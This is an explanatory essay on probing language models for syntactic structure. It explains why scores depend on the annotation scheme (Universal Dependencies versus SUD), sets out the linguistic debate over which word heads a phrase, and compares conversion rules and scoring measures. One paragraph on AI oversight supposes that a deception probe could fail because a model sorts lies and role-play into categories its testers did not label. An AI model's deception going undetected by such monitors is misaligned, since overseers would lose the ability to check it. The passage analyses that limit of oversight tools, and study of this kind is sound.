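# When a language model's internal categories are sound but differ from the labels used to test it

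## What a probe tests and where its labels come from

Probing is a way of finding out what a language model represents. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. For every word it reads, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states. Researchers who probe a model try to recover from these numbers something that people have already marked in the text, very often the grammatical structure of the sentence, and they treat the human marking as the right answer. But linguists disagree about some of the marking, so a model can do badly on the test while encoding an analysis that some linguists would accept.

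### One sentence, two trees

A common way to describe the structure of a sentence such as "The dog has chased the cat from the room", meaning that the dog drove the cat out, is to link its words in pairs, where one word is the head and the other depends on it. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) informally describes the head as the main word of a phrase. In "the cat", "the" depends on "cat". In a dependency tree for the whole sentence, every word but one attaches to exactly one head, and the remaining word is the root.

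Which word is the main one, or head, depends on the annotation scheme, the written rules by which annotators turn sentences into labelled structures. Universal Dependencies (UD) is the more widely used scheme, and by the end of 2020 its contributors had annotated text in 104 languages. *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2018) proposed an alternative, SUD. The schemes differ mainly in how they treat content words and function words. Content words carry lexical meaning, like the noun "dog" and the main verb "chased". Function words mark grammar, like the auxiliary "has", the preposition "from" and the article "the". UD treats content words as heads and attaches function words to them, whereas SUD treats most function words, though not articles, as heads.

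| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | dog | dog |
| dog | chased | has |
| has | chased | none (root) |
| chased | none (root) | has |
| the | cat | cat |
| cat | chased | chased |
| from | room | chased |
| the | room | room |
| room | chased | from |

Four of the nine words (the three articles and "cat") have the same head in both columns. The other five differ because of two reversals. "Has" and "chased" swap places as root and dependent, and "dog" changes heads because SUD attaches the subject to the auxiliary. "From" and "room" also swap, so SUD attaches "from" rather than "room" to the verb. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two reversals to introduce the schemes.

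Under the 2018 SUD rules, "from" belongs under "chased" only if "from the room" is an argument of the verb. An argument is a phrase that the verb itself calls for, as "chased" calls for something chased, while a modifier adds a circumstance, such as "yesterday". In those rules, Gerdes and colleagues left a verb's arguments (other than the subject) on the main verb but moved all modifiers to the auxiliary, "for the sake of simplicity". Someone who read the rules strictly and took "from the room" for a modifier would therefore attach "from" to "has".

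Syntacticians disagree about phrases like this one. Universal Dependencies' guidelines, *Syntax*, list phrases of source among the disputed cases and do not distinguish complements from modifiers at all. Later SUD practice favours the tree in the table. *Starting a new treebank?* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2021) keeps complements on the main verb and places modifiers by word order. On the SUD project's website, the example "I'm happy about this" has "about" as a modifier of "happy", although the 2018 shortcut would have put it under the verb. The table is therefore a fair SUD analysis, but reaching it took a judgement call even within a single scheme.

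### Where the gold labels come from

A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated with trees under one scheme. When researchers test a model against a treebank, the treebank's trees serve as the gold labels, the answers that count as right. Sometimes annotators produce these trees by hand, as they did for all 16,622 sentences of the UD English Web Treebank. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) uses this treebank.

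Other gold trees are produced partly by software. The Penn Treebank, a standard source of annotated newspaper English, marks phrases but not their heads, so a program derives dependency trees from the phrases by rule. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) still takes its labels from this procedure. The resulting trees follow Stanford Dependencies, an ancestor of UD in which the auxiliary depends on the main verb, as in UD, but the preposition is the head of its noun, as in SUD, so the example with the dog and the cat would get a third tree. Software also produced the SUD trees in the experiments of Kulmizev and colleagues, by converting UD treebanks.

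The people who write these schemes are open about the choices in them. UD's maintainers acknowledge in their guidelines that making function words dependents is "at odds with many versions of dependency grammar". Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Dependencies v2*, call the status of prepositions, auxiliaries and similar words "controversial", and add that some links in a UD tree are better understood as technical devices than as claims about heads. Researchers who use the labels to study language models tend to leave out this caution. Kulmizev and colleagues complain that many studies use UD to train and evaluate probes without mentioning that it rests on disputed theoretical assumptions.

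### What the probe does with them

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a human label from another model's internal states. The best-known example for syntax is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). It is a single linear transformation of the model's word vectors, fitted so that words separated by more links in the gold tree end up farther apart. The predicted tree is the one that connects all the words with the shortest total distance.

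Hewitt and Manning applied this to ELMo and BERT, two language models of the period. Both had learned from text alone, without being given trees or rewarded for producing them. If a probe this simple can rebuild the trees, then the models probably formed something like them on their own, because it helped them predict words. The probe has to be simple because a large enough network could itself learn to parse sentences from almost any informative input, and its success would not be evidence that the models had formed trees.

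The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of gold links that the predicted tree contains, ignoring their direction. Hewitt and Manning reported 82.5 per cent for the best layer of the larger BERT model and 77.0 for ELMo. Both figures need to be compared with baselines. Linking each word to the next one scores 48.9, because so many English dependencies join neighbours. A version of ELMo whose upper network had random, untrained weights reached 59.8. On that comparison, training the upper network accounts for about 17 of ELMo's 77 points. This is still good evidence of learned structure, though much weaker than a reader would infer from the 77 alone.

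A stricter measure, the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), is the share of words assigned the correct head, so the direction of each link counts. To use it, Kulmizev and colleagues had to combine the distance probe with another that estimates each word's depth in the tree, because distance alone doesn't show which end of a link is the head.

Suppose a model encodes the SUD tree for the example perfectly, and a tester reads out that tree and scores it against UD. Four of the nine words have the right head, so the UAS is 44 per cent. The UUAS, which ignores direction, is 75 per cent, because the two trees share six of their eight links. The SUD tree lacks the UD links "dog"–"chased" and "room"–"chased". The crude method of joining neighbouring words gets four of the eight UD links.

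Hewitt and Manning anticipated this difficulty. They note that probing for distance avoids "somewhat arbitrary decisions" about prepositional phrases, articles and auxiliaries, and lets the representation "disagree" with the gold tree on these points while keeping roughly the same overall shape. This solves only part of the problem, because an undirected score ignores reversed links but still counts the links that moved as a result as errors. A perfect SUD analysis therefore still loses a quarter of the marks.

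### Three readings of a low score

A low score can mean that the model lacks the structure, that the probe missed it, or that the model has another sound structure, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Sometimes we can be sure that vectors lack the structure a probe looks for. One of Hewitt and Manning's baselines uses ELMo's word vectors before context is added, so a word has the same vector wherever it appears. These vectors carry no information about word order and cannot contain the tree of a particular sentence. They score 26.8 per cent, well below the baseline that links each word to the next.

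Most cases are less clear. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested probes on sentences built for the purpose, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. It seems unlikely that the models lose track of a subject after two adverbs. The probe may be at least partly at fault, because a second linear probe, which also learns the direction and type of each link, lost accuracy more slowly on the same internal states. The information it recovered must have been present in those states even where the simpler probe failed.

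Some of the poor recovery may still come from the model. Vigneaux and colleagues broke the overall score down by type of link and found large differences. In BERT, passive auxiliaries are among the links that the probe recovers best, while links to adverbial clauses ("the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven") are among the worst. Distance explains part of the difference. Another part is associated with how varied the heads of a relation are, and the researchers suspect that the model's attention mechanism may have difficulty encoding a relation whose heads have little in common. This is a conjecture, but it shows that two careful groups can attribute poor recovery to different causes, one to the labels and the other to the model.

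The SUD calculation illustrates the remaining possibility, that the model has a different but sound structure. For simplicity, it assumes that the tester reads out the model's own tree. In practice the probe is trained on the gold labels, which pushes its output towards them. Gerdes and colleagues expected that neural parsers with enough data would learn the rules for turning UD trees into SUD trees on their own, which would remove any difference in their scores. A powerful probe could likewise learn to convert between the two. It would then get a high UD score on a model organised along SUD lines, and the tester would not discover the difference. A weak probe is more likely to show the difference, but the result would also include the probe's own errors.

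A model may also encode distinctions that the gold labels do not contain. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) compares questions like "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In UD, the embedded subject ("him" or "he") is always one link from its verb. But in all 13 models tested, at most layers, the distance the probe measured was longer in the "expect" type than in the "see" type, and shorter in the "think" type. Someone who checked only for agreement with UD would see these differences as small probe errors that look like noise.

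### When the categories differ

UD and SUD differ in their ontology, the set of categories and relations in which a person, a scheme or a model represents a domain. An ontology mismatch is a difference between a model's categories and those of its human testers. A translation is a rule that turns statements in one ontology into statements in another. Such rules exist between UD and SUD in both directions, with small losses.

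Not every departure from the gold labels deserves to count as an ontology, or the term would excuse any mistake. A model's internal ontology is valid when it has three marks:

- It is consistent, so that like cases get like analyses; a model that made "has" the head in one sentence and "chased" in the next, with no pattern behind the choice, would fail here.
- It generalises, so that the same categories fit sentences which played no part in finding them.
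- It plays a causal part in the model's processing, so that altering the internal state which carries a category alters what the model goes on to compute.

An internal state can play a causal part in a model's later representations or in its output. Chen and Chin show that swapping internal states between sentences changes the later representations, but they leave open whether the output relies on those states.

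This matters for AI oversight because people who inspect a model's internals look for categories they named beforehand. To build a probe for deception, someone must first collect statements and label them deceptive or honest. If the probe then performs poorly, the model may have no such category, or the probe may be too weak to find it. The model may also group the statements differently, with one category for both bluffing and role-play and another for lies that serve a goal. For a syntactic probe, a tester can examine that last possibility by swapping in the SUD treebank and rerunning the test, but there is no comparable second set of labels for deception.

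## Why linguists disagree about which word heads a phrase

Two sets of syntactic labels exist because linguists have never agreed on what makes a word a head. Hudson (1987), in *Zwicky on heads*, traced the term to Henry Sweet, who in 1891 used "head-word" for any word to which another is subordinate. Hudson observed that the grammatical theories of the 1980s still defined the head as the element to which the rest of the construction is subordinate. The theories differed on what kind of subordination this is. One word may determine where the phrase can occur, for example, while its neighbour carries the inflection or most of the meaning.

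### Eight criteria and three phrases

Hudson was replying to Arnold Zwicky, whose working paper *Heads* (1984) collected eight possible senses of "head" and applied them to six kinds of English phrase. The paper became a much-discussed journal article the next year. Five of the six kinds occur in "The dog has chased the cat from the room". Three of these pair a function word with a content word or phrase: an article with its noun, an auxiliary with its verb, and a preposition with its noun phrase. The table applies Zwicky's verdicts on those three to the example.

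| What makes a word the head | "the room" | "has chased" | "from the room" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the same distribution as the whole phrase | room | chased | neither |
| It is the choosier partner, combining with fewer kinds of phrase | the | has | from |
| It carries the inflection that matters to the rest of the sentence | room | has | unclear |
| The phrase cannot do without it | room | chased | from (weak evidence) |
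| It governs its partner, dictating the partner's form | room | has | from |
| Its partner agrees with it | room | no evidence | no evidence |
| Dependency grammar makes it the head, as Zwicky understood that tradition | room | chased | from |
| Its meaning is what the partner's meaning operates on | room | chased | room |

The distribution test, which goes back to the American structuralists, picks as head the word that can occur roughly where the whole phrase can. "Penguins" can occur roughly where "those penguins" can, so the noun is the head. "From the room" has no head by this test, since neither "chased the cat from" nor "chased the cat the room" is grammatical. Taken literally, the test also fails for "the room", because "chased the cat from room" is ungrammatical. Zwicky avoided this problem by comparing whole categories. Plural nouns and names can stand alone, so nouns in general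 have "roughly" the right distribution. Lichte (2021), in *Against strict headedness in syntax*, calls this cherry-picking.

The auxiliary shows how much the choice of head depends on how broad the categories are. Zwicky made the verb phrase the head because verb phrases occur both with and without auxiliaries. But removing "has" from "has chased" works only because "chased" is both a past tense and a participle. When a verb's forms differ, removing the auxiliary can leave an ungrammatical string, as when "the dog has eaten the fish" becomes "the dog eaten the fish". "Has" lets the phrase serve as the main predicate. *Improving Surface-syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD)* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2019) also appeals to distribution, but concludes that it favours function words as heads. Criteria with the same name therefore give opposite answers for "has chased", apparently because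 one compares broad categories and the other compares forms.

The inflection test gives a clearer result for the auxiliary. "Has" becomes "have" when the subject is plural, while "chased" stays the same. English doesn't inflect prepositions this way, so the test is of little use for "from the room". Lichte reports that in the 1985 article Zwicky came to favour the inflection test over the other criteria, and treated the preposition as the head of prepositional phrases by analogy with "inform Sandy of the news", where "of" marks an argument of the verb.

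Government gives the most consistent results. "Has" requires the past participle "chased", whereas "is" would require "chasing" and "will", "chase". "From" requires "him" rather than "he". Zwicky had to stretch the notion to cover articles, arguing that nouns select their determiners, as in "many penguins" but "little sand". Lichte objects that determiners also select nouns. In "each penguin", the noun rules out "much", but "each" also requires a singular countable noun.

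Agreement seems to favour the noun, since "room" takes "this" and "rooms" takes "these". Müller (2022), in *Headless in Berlin*, tried the tests on German, where word forms show more of the grammar, and found evidence for both the noun and the article. A German noun determines the gender of its article, but the article determines the ending of any adjective between them ("ein kluger Mann", a smart man, but "der kluge Mann", the smart man). Most of the tests left Müller undecided, and the eventual argument for the noun relied on other evidence, including idioms.

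The obligatoriness test depends heavily on how one treats ellipsis. A speaker asked whether anything has chased the cat can answer "the dog has", which leaves out the verb and keeps the auxiliary. Zwicky set such answers aside because the listener has to recover the missing verb from context, while a sentence without an auxiliary leaves nothing to recover. The distinction is reasonable, but Lichte doubts that anyone can draw it without relying on a theory.

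The last criterion is meaning, which has two versions. In the traditional one, a phrase describes a kind of whatever its head describes, so "has chased" describes a kind of chasing. This doesn't help with "from the room", which isn't a kind of room. Zwicky's more precise version treats the function word as an operation on the content word or phrase, and calls the content word or phrase the head. Zwicky found it "very distressing" that this semantic head is never the member that places more restrictions on what it can combine with, although both notions started from clear cases.

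The chart is more orderly than Zwicky's summary of it, "great chaos", suggests. The last row gives exactly the heads that UD chooses for these three phrases, and the government row gives SUD's. The row for the choosier partner gives the heads of Word Grammar, the dependency theory that Hudson has developed since the 1980s, in which articles are heads too. The row Zwicky labelled dependency grammar gives the heads of Stanford Dependencies, the older scheme behind many English gold labels. Nobody designed these schemes by picking a row, and three phrases are a small sample, but each scheme seems to follow a different and fairly consistent criterion.

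Hudson's reply defended a single head for each phrase. In *Heads, bases and functors*, Zwicky (1993) argued that Hudson could pick out a unique head only by abandoning some tests and reinterpreting others. He also argued that syntacticians use "head" for at least three distinct notions, and that syntax needs all of them.

Lichte goes further and argues that the rule that every phrase has exactly one head is an axiom linguists bring to the data. Lichte ran four tests on the German for "The pupil ate many green apples", applying them to the whole sentence, its subject and its object. Only the semantic test found exactly one head each time, and Lichte gives other sentences where it too works less well. For example, "sprang in der Schule" means jumped around inside the school and "sprang in die Schule" means jumped into it, so the preposition and the case of the article together determine the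 meaning. Others defend the axiom. Hudson (2024), in *HPSG and Dependency Grammar*, reviews the evidence for phrases without heads and rejects it. Müller accepts a few headless phrases, such as those with the pattern of "day by day", but regards them as exceptions.

A dependency tree gives each phrase exactly one head, so a probe that must output a tree cannot show that the model represents two candidates for the head, or none.

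### UD's defence

UD's designers don't claim to have found the one true head of "has chased". Their defence starts from the idea of the nucleus, which comes from Lucien Tesnière, the French linguist whose 1959 book started modern dependency grammar. A nucleus is one or more words that enter into dependencies as a unit. In "from the room", the noun is the semantic centre and the other two words have grammatical functions, so Tesnière called the nucleus "dissociated". He did not regard the link between the parts of a nucleus as an ordinary dependency. In his account, the preposition converts a noun phrase into something that can modify a verb, an operation he called transfer.

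On this view the real dependencies hold between nuclei, but a UD tree has to connect individual words, so one word in each nucleus must act as its formal head. *Function Words in Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Nivre and Zeman, 2024) explains that UD always gives this role to the content word to keep trees parallel across languages.

Their main example compares "The dog will chase the cat from the room" with a Finnish sentence of four words, "koira" (dog), "jahtaa" (chase), "kissan" (cat) and "huoneesta" (from the room). The ending on "huoneesta" means "from", and Finnish has no articles. The Finnish tree has three links, joining the verb to each of the nouns, and UD's English tree contains all three. Under SUD's rules, the English tree would keep only the link between "chase" and "cat", because "dog" would attach to "will" and "room" to "from". This is a reason to prefer UD for comparing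 languages or training one parser on many of them.

The boundary between an ending and a separate word also changes over time. De Marneffe and colleagues counted the words that mark the role of a noun, mostly prepositions and postpositions, in treebanks of 72 languages. These make up 21 per cent of words in Hindi but less than 1 per cent in its predecessor Sanskrit, and 17 per cent in Portuguese but 9 per cent in Latin. The figure for Japanese is 23 per cent, but this depends on which of three traditions is used to divide the text into words, and in another tradition Japanese would have few function words. Under a scheme that makes function words heads, the trees would change with these decisions about word division, while the links between content words would stay the same.

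As de Marneffe and colleagues acknowledge, this parallelism has limits. UD attaches every function word directly to its content word, so the tree for "could have gone" does not show that "could" applies to "have gone". UD also requires a decision about when a word has become a function word. French can express the future with a verb ending ("je me promènerai") or with a form of "go" ("je vais me promener"). UD still treats that "go" as a main verb and makes it the root, so two sentences with much the same meaning get different trees.

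De Marneffe and colleagues reply to critics that people misread the trees. A link in UD carries a label, such as subject, object or auxiliary, and they write that the labels "are more important than the structure of the tree". In their view, the labels for function words mark membership in a nucleus, and readers should not take them to indicate subordination.

The usual probing scores, UAS and UUAS, ignore the labels on links. In the UD tree for "The dog has chased the cat from the room", five of the eight links attach function words (three articles, one auxiliary and one preposition). Most of a model's score on this sentence therefore depends on links that, according to UD's designers, don't show which word is subordinate to which. Only the other three, between the verb and its nouns, are dependencies in Tesnière's sense.

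### The case for function words as heads

Critics of UD judge the trees as accounts of sentence structure. In *The status of function words in dependency grammar*, Osborne and Gerdes (2019) concluded that UD's choices about function words "are not supported linguistically". They still considered the treebanks very valuable, because a program can convert them almost completely to a format with a better linguistic basis.

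One of the critics' arguments is about which strings of words form units. Linguists test for units by replacing, moving or omitting words. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room, and the puppy has too", the second clause omits "chased the cat from the room". Those words form a complete subtree (a word together with everything below it) in a SUD tree, but not in the UD tree, where the subtree under "chased" is the entire sentence. When the main verb is missing, UD puts the auxiliary at the top of the clause instead. No such change is necessary in SUD because the auxiliary is already at the top.

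Subject–verb agreement provides another argument. "The dog has" becomes "the dogs have", so the auxiliary agrees directly with the subject. SUD links the two words, while UD connects them only through "chased". *The Status of Function Words in Dependency Grammar* (Osborne 2024) counts this among the main differences in how the two kinds of tree explain grammar. UD's designers could answer that their trees were never meant to show surface facts such as agreement. This is a fair answer, but it means giving up the claim that a UD tree describes everything a grammarian would call structure.

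SUD's designers also argue, in Osborne's summary, that clear syntactic criteria for headhood remove the practical need to decide which words are function words. UD has to make that decision, as the French future shows.

The later tradition in dependency grammar also favors the critics. Osborne and Maxwell (2015), in *A Historical Overview of the Status of Function Words in Dependency Grammar*, traced the question from Tesnière onwards, and Osborne's later survey reports that by about 2000 most dependency grammarians treated auxiliaries, prepositions and subordinating conjunctions (such as "whether") as heads. The earlier record is mixed. In 1883, Franz Kern placed auxiliaries and verbs together at a single point in the tree. Tesnière put most function words at the same level as their content words, so he supports neither modern scheme very well. Peter Matthews still made auxiliaries dependents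 in 1981. Some later grammarians also differed from the majority. *Function Words in Praguian Functional Generative Description* (Hajičová, Panevová and colleagues, 2024) describes the framework of the Prague school, which puts prepositions above nouns but the Czech auxiliary "být" (be) below its verb. A majority of specialists is some evidence about which analysis works better for describing sentences, but it has less bearing on a scheme built mainly to compare languages.

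Linguists divide differently over articles. Most dependency grammarians treat "room" as the head of "the room", and UD and SUD agree on this. Word Grammar treats "the" as the head, and since the 1980s many phrase-structure grammarians have also treated the determiner as the head of what used to be called a noun phrase. Hudson later proposed that the article and noun depend on each other, which a tree with one head per word cannot represent.

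According to Osborne, SUD's designers concede that their syntactic criteria do not easily settle which word heads "the room", so they choose the noun on the basis of meaning, because "the room" denotes the type of thing that "room" denotes. That is a legitimate tie-breaker, but UD uses the same sort of reason to make "chased" the head of "has chased". The schemes therefore differ partly in how soon they use meaning to choose a head.

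### What the choice changes

Osborne shows why the choice matters with two trees for the sentence "I am wondering whether the students have been working on syntax". One tree makes function words heads throughout, including "the", and the other makes content words heads. Osborne measures dependency distance as the number of words between a word and its head. Linguists use this distance to study how hard sentences are to process. They also classify languages by whether heads tend to come before their dependents (head-initial) or after them (head-final). The last column of the table gives the same counts for a tree built by SUD's rules, which differs from Osborne's first tree only in making "the" a dependent of "students".

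| | Function words as heads | Content words as heads | SUD's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels in the tree | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean dependency distance | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Head-initial links | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Head-final links | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Links between neighbouring words | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

English looks mostly head-initial in the first tree and mostly head-final in the second. Much of the difference in distance comes from a few long links. When content words are heads, "working" depends directly on "wondering", five words away. Making function words the heads puts "whether" and "have" between them in the tree, which splits the long link into shorter ones.

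UD's designers would not draw that conclusion about English from the second tree, because they exclude function words when they measure head direction. This leaves four links in the sentence, two in each direction. De Marneffe and colleagues count this way over whole treebanks and find that English is more head-initial than head-final, which matches the usual view. The apparent reversal therefore comes from treating every link as the same kind of dependency. Osborne is still uneasy about the excluded links. Japanese grammar is almost entirely head-final, but UD gives it many head-initial links because Japanese function words follow the words UD attaches them to.

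The last row of the table matters most for testing a language model. It shows that a crude method that joins each word to the next would recover nine of the ten links under SUD's rules but only four under UD's. One sentence proves little about English as a whole, but it shows that a raw score of 80 per cent can be impressive under UD and worse than the crude method under SUD.

### Discovered heads and chosen heads

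These arguments reflect a disagreement about what sort of fact headhood is. Igor Mel'čuk, whose Meaning-Text Theory dates from the late 1950s, thinks linguists discover heads. According to Osborne, Mel'čuk holds that linguists should not postulate that a function word governs another word, because it "simply is governor or dependent", and they have to find out which. His definitions for doing so are based on the larger constructions a phrase can enter, the word that connects it morphologically to its surroundings, and what the phrase means. By these criteria, auxiliaries and prepositions govern their content words, but articles do not govern their nouns.

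UD's designers treat the tree as something people build for a purpose. They say its shape is meant to maximise the dependencies that languages share, and they welcome SUD as a second format so that users can choose whichever suits their work. They still describe UD as a theory, and they think that all languages have predicates, arguments and modifiers, but they make no such claim about the direction of the link between "has" and "chased".

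Suppose a language model represents "has" as a dependent of "chased". If Mel'čuk is right, that analysis is wrong, however well the model predicts words, and so are UD's trees when read as claims about surface syntax. If UD's designers are right, the analysis is not an error, though it may be more or less convenient for some task. The model could still be wrong about the dependencies they consider real, for example by representing the cat as the chaser, which would be an error under either scheme.

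Mel'čuk's view is hard to apply to a model because his definitions refer to how phrases behave. A model could correctly predict a participle after "has", agreement between "has" and "dog", and which phrases can fill which positions, and a probe could still recover a UD tree from its internal states. Its predictions would account for all the facts by which Mel'čuk identifies the governor. To call the model wrong about heads, one would have to argue that the arrangement of its internal states is itself a claim about grammar. W. V. Quine raised a related doubt about rival grammars that fit the same sentences.

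A single theory can also include both trees. Mel'čuk's framework and the Prague school's each describe a sentence at two syntactic levels, a surface level that includes function words and a deeper one that leaves most of them out as separate units. Osborne compares UD to the deeper level. Someone who believes that heads are discovered can therefore accept something close to UD's links between content words as a correct description of the deeper level and SUD's tree as a description of the surface level. A model might likewise represent both trees, in different layers or in different parts of the same internal state.

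Zwicky's later view suggests that testing each notion of head separately would be more direct. To test government, a tester can change "has" to "is" and see whether the model now predicts "chasing". To test agreement, the tester can make the subject plural and see whether the model predicts "have". A model that fails these tests has made an error, whichever word the annotators chose as head.

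## When two annotation schemes say the same thing in different trees

UD and SUD put different words at the head of a phrase, but a program can recover most of one tree from the other. In 2018 Gerdes and colleagues called the schemes "near-isomorphic". They wanted SUD to contain the same information as UD in another form, and they wrote rules to convert trees in both directions. A tester can use such rules to tell a difference in format from a mistake about the sentence. The rules also show where the two schemes contain different information.

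### Converting the example

The rules work on labelled links. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", the UD label for "dog" is nsubj, a subject that is a noun. The label for "room" is obl, which covers any prepositional phrase that depends on a verb. The table lists every link that changes. It omits the three articles, which keep their heads and their label, det.

| Word | UD head and label | SUD head and label |
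|---|---|---|
| dog | chased, nsubj | has, subj |
| has | chased, aux | none, root |
| chased | none, root | has, comp:aux |
| cat | chased, obj | chased, comp:obj |
| from | room, case | chased, udep |
| room | chased, obl | from, comp:obj |

The 2018 converter worked in three steps. It began with coordinated phrases, names and fixed expressions, where UD attaches all the later words to the first one and SUD links them in a chain. The example has none of these. Next, the converter reversed every link with one of four labels: aux for auxiliaries, case for prepositions, cop for the "is" of "is happy", and mark for conjunctions such as "whether". Finally, it replaced UD's labels with SUD's.

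The converter reverses two links in the example. It changes "has" from a dependent of "chased" to its head, and "has" replaces "chased" as the root. Likewise, "from" becomes the head of "room" and replaces it as a dependent of "chased".

Some of the other words that depended on "chased" also have to move. Wisniewski and Lacroix (2017), who reversed links in UD treebanks for 38 languages in *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing*, explain why. If the function word stands between the old head and one of its dependents, leaving that dependent attached to the old head makes links cross. "Has" stands between "dog" and "chased", so "dog" moves to "has". "Cat" and "from" come after "chased", so they can stay attached to it. For modifiers, the current SUD rules also follow word order and avoid crossings where possible, but Gerdes and colleagues concede that getting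 every modifier right would require rules and word lists for each language.

The converter could not do this from the links alone. In UD, "room" has two dependents to its left, "from" and "the", and only their labels show that the first link should be reversed and the second kept. To convert SUD back to UD, the converter also needs word classes, because SUD labels both "cat" and "room" comp:obj, and the converter has to reverse the link whose head is a preposition and keep the link whose head is a verb. A structural probe outputs links with no labels or directions. A tester who wanted to convert its output would have to get the word classes from somewhere else.

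### What the converter has to guess

The example converts cleanly partly because it has only one auxiliary. In "The dog would have chased the cat", SUD makes "would" the head of "have" and "have" the head of "chased". The UD tree is flatter and doesn't contain this order, so SUD's designers use the rule of thumb that the function word nearer the verb combines with it first.

This works for English, but not for every language. German can put one auxiliary on each side of the verb, as in "wird … erhalten haben" (will have received), and then distance doesn't show which auxiliary is higher in the tree. In Wolof, a West African language, the auxiliary next to the verb sometimes combines last. UD trees also don't show whether "good" in "good food and coffee" also describes the coffee, and they give idioms no internal structure.

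By 2021 Gerdes and colleagues had dropped the claim that the schemes were equivalent and described SUD as the richer one. They tested this on a French treebank with 400,220 links. Converting it from UD to SUD and back changed 90 links, or 0.02 per cent. Converting from SUD to UD and back changed 6,231, or 1.56 per cent, and 82 per cent of those changes came from idioms that UD had flattened. The SUD project's website still describes two-way conversion as "nearly perfect", which seems fair for French.

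A round trip that starts from UD can succeed even when the SUD tree in the middle is wrong, so the figure of 90 is weaker evidence of a correct conversion than it seems. If the converter puts "have" above "would" by mistake, the error disappears on the return trip because UD attaches both words to the verb. A tester who checked a translation of a model's categories only by translating back would face the same problem.

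Results also vary across languages. In 2018 Gerdes and colleagues converted 122 treebanks from UD and back. In the median treebank, 98.8 per cent of words had the right head afterwards, and 94.1 per cent had both the right head and the right label. In one Korean treebank, only 71.8 per cent had both. The conversion rules rely on labels and word classes being consistent with each other, and annotators had not always kept them consistent. In another Korean treebank, none of the 323 words labelled as auxiliaries had the auxiliary word class.

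Most of the difficulty in converting SUD to UD comes from UD labels that depend on meaning. SUD labels both "many times" and "an undistinguished student" as modifiers when they start a sentence. UD gives them different labels because it treats the student phrase as a shortened clause ("being an undistinguished student"). The converter tells them apart using a list of nouns that refer to time.

Researchers rarely have to run the conversion themselves. Universal Dependencies (2025) published version 2.17 of its treebanks in November 2025, and SUD announced a matching release a few days later.

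### Scores that forgive a difference of scheme

A fully correct SUD tree for the example gets a UAS of 44 per cent and a UUAS of 75 per cent when scored against UD. After the tree is converted to UD, both scores are 100 per cent.

Suppose a tree in UD format wrongly attaches "from the room" to "cat", as if the cat were from the room. Only "room" has the wrong head, so the UAS is 89 per cent. Without conversion, this tree scores twice as high as the one that captures the correct meaning.

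Parsing researchers met this problem before anyone probed language models, and some looked for scores that would work without conversion. Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011), in *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation*, took three parsers that learn from text without gold trees and changed at most 18 of several thousand parameters so that the parsers followed the gold convention on disputed links. Attachment scores rose by 9 to 15 points, although the parsers had learned nothing new about English.

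Schwartz and colleagues proposed a measure called neutral edge direction, which accepts a word's predicted head if it is the word's gold head, one of its gold dependents, or the head of its gold head (its grandparent). When an edge between two words is reversed, the former head attaches to its gold dependent and the new head attaches to its gold grandparent, so both attachments count as correct. When they scored one set of Penn Treebank conversion rules against another, agreement was 85.6 per cent on the ordinary attachment score and 95.3 per cent on neutral edge direction.

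In the example, the measure counts eight of the nine words in the SUD tree as correct, if the root is treated as attached to an artificial node above the sentence. The exception is "dog", which SUD attaches to "has". In the UD tree, "has" is not the head, dependent or grandparent of "dog", so the measure accepts the reversed link but not the change of attachment that follows from it.

Neutral edge direction is also too lenient. It gives a perfect score to a flat tree, in which all the other words depend directly on "chased", because every word in the UD tree is at most two links below "chased". Schwartz and colleagues knew that their measure would accept some real errors, such as making "big" the head of "big house", and advised reporting the ordinary attachment score beside it. Reporting both scores doesn't help here, because the flat tree scores higher than the SUD tree on each.

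*Evaluating Dependency Parsing*, by Tsarfaty, Nivre and Andersson, objects that neutral edge direction covers only short chains of links and cannot take labels into account. It also objects to conversion rules, because people write them by hand and can introduce errors. It proposes comparing the groups of words in each tree, where a group is a word together with all the words below it.

In the example, the UD tree has four groups of more than one word: "the dog", "the cat", "from the room" and the whole sentence. The SUD tree also has "the room" and "chased the cat from the room". The groups found in both gold trees form a shared gold tree. The score depends on how many groups must be added to or deleted from a parser's tree to reach the shared tree, relative to the size of the two trees. It ignores deletions that would also be needed to turn the parser's own gold tree into the shared tree,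 so a parser trained on SUD is not penalized for "the room".

The table shows each measure's results for the three trees. Its last column counts the edits that Tsarfaty and colleagues' method would penalize if labels were ignored.

| Tree | UAS | UUAS | Neutral edge direction | Edits charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right reading, SUD format | 44% | 75% | 89% | 0 |
| Wrong reading, UD format | 89% | 88% | 89% | 2 |
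| Every other word under "chased" | 56% | 50% | 100% | 3 |

Only the last column ranks the trees sensibly. The method also worked on real parsers. Tsarfaty and colleagues trained one parser on two versions of the Penn Treebank. Wherever there was a choice of head, one version used the content word and the other used the function word. Each model got about 89 per cent of heads right against its own version and about 61 per cent against the other. Against the shared gold tree, they scored 95.0 and 94.9 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a different parser, a statistically significant gap of 0.2 points remained.

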